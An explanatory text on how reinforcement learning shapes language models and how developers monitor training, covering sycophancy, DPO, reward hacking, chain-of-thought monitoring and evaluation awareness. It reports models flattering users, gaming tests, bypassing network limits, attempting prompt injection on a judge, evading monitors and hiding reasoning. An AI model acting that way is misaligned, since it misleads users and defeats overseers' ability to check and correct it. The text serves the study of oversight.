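A habit of mentioning goblins is about the easiest bias to find, because people laugh at it and a program can count the word. If the same reward had instead made the model slightly more optimistic about business plans, there would have been no word to search for, and users would have had no reason to report encouraging feedback.

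### A reward for being liked

A GPT-4o update that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI combines several rewards during reinforcement learning, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks the new reward probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy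 in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A modest change of weighting can do this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.4, and user feedback favours the flattering one by 0.6. If feedback counts half as much as the main reward, the frank answer is ahead by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If feedback counts four-fifths as much, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.08. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy's share of frank answers falls from 73 per cent to 31 per cent, even though neither reward has changed and neither is obviously unreasonable.

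OpenAI did look at the model before releasing it, in several ways:

- Its automatic tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.
- Its safety tests concentrated on severe harms and malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also part of the new reward, so the trial was a poor check on whether that reward was leading the model astray.
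- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and their instructions didn't ask about sycophancy.

OpenAI went ahead with the release because the numbers were good, despite the testers' unease. It has since called this the wrong decision. People had seen a sign of the fault and could have stopped the release, but nobody had decided beforehand how much a vague complaint from an experienced tester should count against a favourable trial.

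By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer can recover this quickly when it still has a good earlier model and the fault is obvious to many users. OpenAI did not say in either statement how many people took the model's advice in the meantime. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the trial results look good.

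### Doing without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) might seem to avoid these difficulties, since it trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a reward model or sampled answers. It comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy so that the reward is on the left:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers. Any policy therefore implies a reward. An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. In the seedling example, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.60/0.01) = 0.41 for answers with the habit and 0.1 × log(0.40/0.99) = −0.09 for the rest. The gap is 0.50, the reward the example started with.

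DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, gave their paper the subtitle *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Training lowers this loss by ordinary gradient steps, which makes DPO simpler and cheaper than reinforcement learning with PPO.

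DPO doesn't train a separate reward model that an overseer could test, but anyone with both the trained model and the reference model can calculate the implicit reward of any answer. That reward can still pick up the raters' biases, and Lamparth and colleagues extend their argument about bias substitution to it.

The DPO loss depends only on how much more likely the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when both become less likely. This happens, for example, if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may include ones that no rater has seen. In reinforcement learning, the reward model would at least score some of these when the policy sampled them, but standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not sample new answers.

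Over-optimisation also happens with direct methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods as with a separate reward model. Lambert agrees that direct methods are prone to over-optimisation, but he thinks developers can manage the trade-off more easily because they can fix the distance from the reference model.

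### Which weights change, and what stays behind

Both objectives depend only on the probabilities of the network's answers, so they don't specify how the network should change inside. Any weights that produce the same probabilities score equally well.

The formula for the best policy also never reduces a probability to zero. Suppose that half of the reference model's answers are flattering and that flattery lowers the reward by 0.5, with β = 0.1. At the optimum, flattery falls to about 0.7 per cent of answers. A tester who reads 100 answers has an even chance of finding none, and may well think the behaviour has gone.

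Mukherjee and colleagues compared models' weights before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO. They reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) that only about 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights changed. The changed weights were scattered through nearly every part of the network, so an engineer can't look in one place for what the model learned. Some of the other weights may appear unchanged only because of rounding, since programs often store weights at a precision too low to record a very small change.

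*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives more direct evidence that training can bypass an old behaviour without removing it. Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, produce less toxic text. Before training, they identified directions in the network that made toxic words more likely, and training left those directions almost unchanged. Instead, it made many small adjustments in earlier layers, which shifted the activations so that they no longer triggered the toxic directions. When the researchers strengthened the triggers for a few of those directions, the model became toxic again.

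That result covers one behaviour in one old and very small model, and it may not carry over to models trained for far longer. It does agree with the work on emergent misalignment, in which ordinary fixes sometimes left bad behaviour that a trigger could still bring out. A developer who wants to know whether a fault has gone would have to try to bring it back, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few examples and seeing how quickly the fault returns. The developer can't tell from the score that training raised whether the model that praised a plan losing £6 a box has lost the habit of flattery or has learned when to hold it back.

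## Automated graders and training environments

Only part of the reward in current training comes from human raters' labels. The rest comes from language models that judge answers by written instructions, or from programs that check answers. People still write the instructions, tasks and checks, but they read only a small share of the model's output.

### Principles, rubrics and tests

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced raters' judgments of harmfulness with a language model's. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and trained a model in two stages:

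1. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer in the light of a principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

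Raters still judged helpfulness.

An overseer can read a list of principles in a few minutes, argue about it and change it, which she can't do with hundreds of thousands of unexplained preferences. But a principle leaves open how to apply it. If the principles call for both honesty and kindness, the judging model sets the balance between them each time it judges a reply to a business plan, and the overseer would have to read many of its choices to learn what that balance is. Developers also combine principles with human preferences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, post-training aimed at the values in the company's current constitution, and the company still pays workers to choose between answers.

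A rubric is more specific, because someone writes it for one task or one kind of task. For the houseplant plan, it might award 5 points for comparing the price with the cost, 3 for suggesting a way to fix the loss and 2 for a kind tone. A kind answer that misses the loss would then get 2 out of 10. The judge is still a language model, though, and it can be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. If the model being graded writes that it compared the price with the cost and found healthy margins, the judge might award the 5 points even though the model never made the comparison.

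A model can also try to influence its judge directly. During early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw fewer than ten cases of an earlier version of the model attempting a prompt injection, text written to override another model's instructions. The model was working on code that a language-model judge had to accept, and the judge had rejected its submissions several times. Anthropic thinks the attempt would have fooled very few judges.

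A program can grade answers that have a checkable result, by comparing a final number with the right one or by running tests on code. Ai2 called training with such graders reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when it released its Tülu 3 models in 2024. Flattery doesn't affect these programs, but they check only what their authors thought to check. For example, a maths grader that compares only final numbers gives full marks for a correct answer reached by wrong steps.

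| Grader | What people still write | What they usually no longer see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model with principles | The principles and some of the prompts | How the model applies a principle to each pair of answers |
| Model with a rubric | The criteria and the points for each | Whether an answer really earned its points |
| Program | The task, and the tests or the correct answer | How the model got a passing result |

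### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a training task gives the policy a small code repository for the houseplant business. The function that should calculate the profit on each box is missing, and the policy has to make three tests pass. A price of £20 and a cost of £26 should give −6, £20 and £15 should give 5, and £30 and £30 should give 0. The grader runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

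The right solution is a single line that subtracts the cost from the price. But the policy would also get a reward of 1 if it

- wrote a table of the three expected answers, which is useless for any other prices;
- changed the tests so that they accept whatever its function returns; or
- made the program report success and stop before the tests had run.

Training encourages cheating more when honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose the policy cheats in 10 of every 1,000 attempts and cheating always works. If half of the honest attempts succeed, 495 honest attempts and 10 cheating attempts receive rewards. On a much harder task, where only 1 per cent of honest attempts succeed, about 10 of each receive rewards, so half of the behaviour that training reinforces is cheating. Developers need hard tasks to make models more capable, but cheating makes up a larger share of the rewarded attempts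 on those tasks.

The designer can defeat the table of answers by adding hidden tests, such as a price of £18 and a cost of £21. She can also run the tests where the policy can't alter them. Both are good precautions, but each blocks a cheat that someone has already thought of.

OpenAI describes very similar tasks in the training of one of its reasoning models, which had to complete partly written repositories and make all the unit tests pass. During training, the model found two hacks that affected nearly all of its environments (an environment is a task together with its tools and grader). When many environments share code, a model can learn the same cheat in all of them from one flaw in that code. OpenAI had another language model monitor the first model's chain of thought and actions, and found it very good at flagging attempts to get round the tests.

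### Checking environments before training

It is best to find a flaw of this kind before any training on it. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes a review, done before training, that looks for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between a prompt's instructions and what the grader rewards. In the houseplant repository, the prompt might say to give losses as positive numbers while the tests accept only −6. A model that followed the instructions would get no reward, and training would favour one that ignored them.

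Anthropic found and fixed many problems this way. It also says it hasn't measured how effective the review is, and it knows the review missed some faulty environments because they led the model to behave badly in training. The number of problems found doesn't show how effective the review is without an estimate of how many there were. If reviewers fixed 300 flawed environments, for example, that might be nearly all of them or only a third. One way to estimate the share caught would be to plant 50 known flaws among the environments and count how many the review finds.

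A separate check screened for environments that might encourage a model to seek power. The criteria were whether a task rewarded goals that reach far beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model get a high reward. No environment scored highly, and people who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing of concern. This is reasonable evidence against an obvious incentive to seek power, but it covers only the incentives those two criteria describe.

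### Reading the episodes

To check Mythos Preview during training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of its reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries, and some of the transcripts behind them, at many points during training.

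Anthropic reports that the model sometimes bypassed network restrictions to download data that let it take shortcuts in its task. Attempts occurred in about 0.05 per cent of episodes, and about 0.01 per cent succeeded. In about 0.2 per cent, the model gave itself more access than the environment allowed, for example by recovering information deliberately hidden from it. It also deleted failing tests instead of fixing the fault, invented missing data and cited sources it hadn't consulted. Anthropic saw no clear sign of a goal beyond completing the task.

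This would have been impossible without automation. If the sample contained 300,000 transcripts and each took ten minutes to read, one person would need 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work, to read them all. Successful escapes at a rate of 0.01 per cent would appear about 30 times in that sample, and a person who read 100 transcripts would almost certainly see none.

However, a summary can leave out important details. For example, "The model wrote the missing function and all tests passed" accurately summarizes an episode in which the function was a table of three answers. The transcript doesn't show everything either. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity and found a few training episodes in which it was considering how a grader would score its work without writing this down. In one, it was considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

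Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on known examples of bad behaviour. The component reliably detected several datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It also detected about 90 per cent of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough for Anthropic to have treated them as severe. Those that got through included the following:

- The model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor classed as inefficient rather than as an attempted hack.
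- The model completed only the part of the task that the grader would check, or looked for easy points.
- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

It is worrying if a monitor misses confident wrong answers, because these are also hard for raters and reward models to catch. For example, if a grader accepted the false claim about healthy margins in the houseplant answer and a monitor failed to flag it, the error would pass both checks.

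Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had caught, to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1 and 60 per cent, but every hack still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent of the hacks no longer counted as severe. Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically harsh, since the company doesn't train the model against this monitor. But the 90 per cent figure comes from hacks that were already known, so it may overstate how well the monitor would do on new ones.

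### Faults that leave traces in the data

Anthropic sorts the ways a model might become misaligned by whether someone could detect them in its post-training data, which includes the episodes:

| Source of misalignment | How it arises | Detectable in post-training data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Training rewards the bad behaviour itself, such as hard-coding the answers to tests | Yes |
| Emergent | Training rewards one fault, and the model generalises to different and possibly worse ones | Yes |
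| Pretraining | The model learns the behaviour from the corpus, and later training doesn't suppress it enough | No |
| Proxy | Examples that are harmless individually add up to a misleading pattern | No |
| Deceptive alignment | The model hides its reasoning and deliberately produces harmless-looking data | No |

A table of answers in the houseplant repository is a direct fault that anyone who reads the code can see. If the model later told users that it had tested work it hadn't tested, that would be an emergent fault, and the clue in the data would be the original cheating.

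"Detectable" here means that a good enough reader could find the sign, not that anyone did. Developers can also find a sign and misjudge it. Anthropic's monitoring picked up behaviour loosely similar to the reckless shortcuts that Mythos Preview later took in internal use. Anthropic was somewhat concerned, but it couldn't tell how the behaviour would carry over to real work, and it underestimated the risk.

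Anthropic argues that at current levels of capability, the most dangerous kinds of misalignment would leave signs in the training data, and it calls the protection its training process provides "moderately strong". The argument is weakest for deceptive alignment, because the model's deception would keep the data looking harmless. There, Anthropic has to rely on tests of the finished model for evidence that its models aren't yet good enough at hiding misalignment.

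Developers can change later training in response to what they learn from monitoring and early use. After the reckless shortcuts were discovered, Anthropic added environments that penalise a model for destructive workarounds and for taking more access than it should have. These environments give no reward for finishing the task, because that would give the highest score to a model that took the same shortcut and hid it. In some of them, the episode begins after the misbehaviour, and the model has to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse.

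### Chains of thought in the graders' view

Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, since a model trained that way may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave reward code access to chains of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

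Redwood Research criticised the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought). A separate error had already exposed chains of thought in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood thinks Anthropic should have changed its procedures then. It suspects that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It estimates that one person could have noticed the fault in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of weeks to set up. Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing the error and accepted that the company's safety claims didn't depend much on chains of thought.

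Redwood Research also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a program to search its past training runs and found that it had made the same mistake. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the graders involved had scored 1.5 per cent of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's claim that a random check of 100 samples would probably have caught Anthropic's 8 per cent fault is easy to verify. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random samples include at least one affected episode is

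1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

So it is fair to criticise Anthropic for missing the larger fault, but an ordinary spot check would almost certainly have missed the smaller one. At five minutes each, checking 100 samples takes about a working day, and checking 30,000 takes 2,500 hours.

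The calculation assumes that the samples come from every kind of task and that the inspector recognises the fault. If she took all 100 from ordinary coding tasks, she would find nothing, because the error didn't affect those tasks. If she noticed the exposed reasoning in only half of the affected samples, her chance of catching the 8 per cent fault would still be 98 per cent. But nothing in the episode looks wrong, so she has to check exactly what the grader received, and someone must have told her that it shouldn't include the chain of thought.

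A program can detect a grader's access to the chain of thought better than a human reader can, because the fault is so specific. Redwood suggests changing the chain of thought in an episode, leaving everything else the same, and scoring the episode again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader has access to the reasoning. A developer could run this test on every environment before training.

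It is harder to find out afterwards whether such an error did any damage. OpenAI found that graders' scores showed no easily measured effect from seeing the chains of thought, and that a measure of how well monitors could follow the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood was largely reassured, but pointed out that this evidence can't exclude a rare effect. If a model mentioned a troubling goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes and lost reward each time, that would be 15 episodes in every million, too few to show up in the averages, but in a large enough training run it might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood put the chance that the errors had suppressed something of this sort at perhaps 3 per cent.

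### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that models that learned to cheat in coding environments also began to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose clearly at about the point in training when a model started cheating, and models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. In Wang and colleagues' work, however, coding tasks that allowed cheating didn't cause broad misalignment.

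The most direct remedy is to fix the environments so that they don't reward cheating. Developers can also make safety training more varied, or use inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed. In the houseplant repository, they might tell it that any way of passing the tests is acceptable in this exercise. A model that writes a table of answers is then doing what it was asked, so training is less likely to make it generally dishonest. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way still hacked, but they scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

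The belief that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour seems to protect a model from broader misalignment only when it is given in the prompt. Fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents that presented this belief led the model to express it, even under adversarial questioning and in debate, but didn't prevent broader misalignment.

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting as a backup for Mythos Preview, but in Anthropic's own test, the monitor failed to flag one of the known hacks because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible. The measure that stops cheating from spreading can therefore make the cheating itself harder to find. Broader misalignment may also remain hidden behind triggers in the context, a risk that *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises about common remedies.

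Anthropic says that in its experiments, small changes to its normal training haven't readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. It has limited confidence that this finding still applies, because the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

### Overseeing the monitor

Automated monitoring can cover far more than people can. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI expanded after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, the available reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI applies this system whenever it trains its strongest models with reinforcement learning that involves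 tools, and estimates that it adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of running them. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't show that a serious alert is false within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

That is much better coverage than any sample, and people can stop what they find. But the system checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards. A function that contains three memorised answers involves none of these, and neither does unearned praise for a business plan.

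People still have to review the alerts. Suppose one episode in 10,000 contains a serious violation, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of harmless episodes. In 300,000 episodes, it would flag 27 real violations and about 3,000 harmless episodes. Checking all of these at ten minutes each would take around 500 hours. That is a hundredth of the time needed to read everything, but it is still a lot of work, and someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next alert too quickly. A second model can sort the alerts first, but then somebody has to check that model's mistakes as well.

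A monitor can have faults of its own. Two researchers, one from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood, spent three weeks last summer examining OpenAI's monitoring from the inside. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An engineer who saw no alerts from those agents could not have told whether they had behaved well or gone unmonitored. The researchers assessed the system before OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

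Another danger is that a developer gradually trains models to satisfy the monitor. Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping its monitors out of training. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff build a small, separate test that recreates it and try out fixes on that test, using training data of yet another kind. The monitor then remains a fairly independent check on whether the fix worked. Redwood Research points out that selecting against observed cheating can still favour cheating that goes unobserved. If engineers repair every environment where the monitor flags a hack, the remaining hacks are the ones it misses, which is a reason to have people read a random sample of unflagged episodes.

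### Safety cases before training continues

These checks are more useful if someone has to show that they work before training goes ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation earlier, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

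OpenAI's proposal addresses many of the problems that Anthropic's errors exposed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of training data by both agents and people, graders that penalise exploits, and a rule that automated graders should not see chains of thought. Developers would also keep transcripts that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover a preference the model learned from the pretraining corpus or fine-tuning examples unless it appeared in the reinforcement learning episodes.

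OpenAI also wants people to have a reason and the power to object. A member of another team would write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team would have to answer it, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Several senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, training would pause automatically. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, mentions a further requirement, that developers be able to find every use they have made of a misaligned model, including generating data and grading other models. That would help with a fault such as the goblins, which spread through reused training examples.

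The reviewers would all work for the company that wants the model, which limits how independent they can be. But stopping a run is possible. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September after one of them got around a network restriction. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases.

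Outsiders can't judge those safety cases without seeing the evidence behind them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed in November with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. By early December, the two sides were publicly disputing access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief replied that this misrepresented the initial access, that it covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with its transcripts and monitors, and that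 Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

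## Checking the finished model

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so the developer can test a fixed model. These tests measure the combined effect of every earlier stage, including those nobody watched, and can reveal a fault even when nobody knows which stage caused it. How well this works depends on what each kind of check can detect and on the assumptions behind it.

### What a clean result covers

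In a behavioural test, a tester gives the model a prompt and judges its reply. If the model praises a plan that loses £6 on every box, she has found a fault, whatever caused it. If the model points out the loss, she has learned how it handles that plan and, less certainly, how it handles similar ones.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 business plans and finds no bad answers. If the plans were a random sample of what users send, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.1 per cent, which still allows up to 1,000 bad answers in every million requests. But testers write or choose the plans before release, and they may have put the price and the cost in the same paragraph every time. The test would then give almost no evidence about how the model handles plans where the two figures are four pages apart.

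Testers can improve on random sampling by deliberately looking for failures. A good red team may find a fault in an afternoon that random prompts would miss for years. Finding no faults is weaker evidence than finding one, because the result depends on how long the team looked and what it thought to try.

Short tests are a poor guide to long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a destructive shortcut at each step. About 0.1 per cent of ten-step tests will include at least one such shortcut, compared with about 10 per cent of 1,000-step sessions.

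Before giving its staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours on about a dozen sets of tests. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, for example, and other staff replayed a week of real coding prompts. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model's most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

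Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. Its automated auditor, a language model that invents scenarios and plays the other parts in them, cannot easily simulate very long sessions. The worst behaviours were rare, so the team would have needed many more transcripts to see them. Only a few testers had access, which limited the variety of work the model did, and the 24-hour limit encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures.

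OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. The company suspended access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. That was sensible, but the company discovered these failures only after the model had started doing real work.

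Outside testers have often worked only on the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the most serious risks, because the model may have been working inside the company long before then. It notes that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which no test of the weights can reveal.

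### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests assume that the model would act the same way outside the test. This assumption is less reliable when the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The recognition may appear in what the model writes or only in its internal activity.

Anthropic used an activation verbaliser to look for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but did not write this down. The tool turns the activations at one token into a description in ordinary language. The researchers applied it to the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its next reply. Another language model then searched the descriptions for signs of awareness, such as a mention of a simulated safety evaluation. The researchers had already removed scenarios that mentioned testing openly.

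Anthropic's summary figure is that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. The detailed results depend on the unit:

| What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of awareness |
| --- | --- |
| Single turns by the model | 7.6%, and another 9.4% were unclear |
| Conversation branches (each one a separate conversation from the model's side) | 28.7% |
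| Whole investigations, which can include several branches | More than half |

The 29 per cent appears to be the middle figure. The first row includes awareness the model stated, while the other two include only unstated awareness. Some investigations end with a debriefing that is more open about testing, which may raise the last figure.

In one scenario, a simulated credit union customer asked to add a beneficiary to an account and hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis-line details, and in its written reasoning it treated the customer as a person in distress. The verbaliser's descriptions, however, referred to an AI safety test and a rubric for crisis support. The reply was good, but a tester can't tell from it whether the model would take the same care if it didn't suspect a test.

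In ordinary internal coding work, only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3 per cent) showed signs of unspoken awareness of being tested. So the tests look different from everyday work, at least to this model. But they differ in subject as well as realism, and Anthropic accepts that high-stakes real work might also lead the model to wrongly suspect a test. All these rates are rough, because a second detection method was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

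To see whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed activation directions associated with testing and monitoring in an early version of the model, then reran its audits. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

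That is fairly reassuring about Mythos Preview, because it suggests that the model behaved somewhat better in the tests than it otherwise would, but not completely differently. This conclusion depends on the assumption that suppressing those directions removes most of the model's awareness of being tested. The model did write about being in a test less often, which is consistent with that assumption, but awareness could remain in directions that the researchers hadn't identified.

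Ordinary training can increase this kind of reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that during reinforcement learning for capabilities, o3 began to write more often in alignment tests that it seemed to be in one. The share of alignment tests in which it did so rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although none of the training tasks was an alignment test. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't begun to call every test an alignment test.

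OpenAI's researchers place this within a broader category they call metagaming, which is reasoning about graders or monitors that are not part of the scenario's story. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming increased even on a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

The researchers suspect that metagaming is broadly useful for getting high rewards. The coding task with three visible tests shows why it might be. A model that suspects there are hidden tests with other prices has a reason to write the proper function, while one that suspects nobody will look at its code has a reason to write a table of three answers. Both models are metagaming, but a developer may like the first one's result.

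Metagaming didn't reliably make o3 behave better in tests. In several tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high while the model reasoned more and more about oversight. A model can recognise a test and still misjudge which answer will score well.

The picture became harder to read after the rest of o3's training, which included training for alignment:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
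| --- | --- | --- |
| Records show values over a limit, and the model can falsify them | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
| The model learns that a high score will block its deployment | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

The result in the first row looks like a success. It could mean that the model learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or that it still considers who might be checking but no longer writes this down. OpenAI says it is working on ways to tell the two apart.

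### Reading the reasoning

A model's chain of thought can reveal misbehavior that is hard to detect from its actions alone. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a model monitoring another on coding tasks caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought as well as its actions. The monitored model often stated its plans in the chain of thought, sometimes with the words "Let's hack".

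OpenAI's researchers tried penalising such thoughts by lowering the reward whenever the monitor flagged the chain of thought. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

In one example, a model trained without the penalty wrote that it would skip all the tests, then did so. A model trained with the penalty wrote about several possible faults in the code, then replaced a test's check with a line that does nothing, without having made that plan clear in its reasoning.

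Suppose a model cheats in 30 of every 100 episodes and the monitor catches 27. After training with the penalty, it cheats in 15 and the monitor catches one. The cheating has halved, but alerts have fallen by 96 per cent, so a developer who watched only the alerts would think the problem had nearly gone.

OpenAI deliberately let the monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought. A monitor that could also read the code would probably have caught the missing check, so the experiment doesn't show that penalised models can escape every monitor. It does explain why developers try to keep graders from seeing chains of thought, and why Anthropic was criticised for accidentally letting graders see them in about 8 per cent of episodes.

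A model can also leave its reasons out of its written text when nobody has deliberately penalised them. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (small programs inside a document). It used them anyway and added an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, to its script. Anthropic's verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead a checker, but the model's written text never mentioned one. Anthropic didn't test whether these internal signs affected what the model did.

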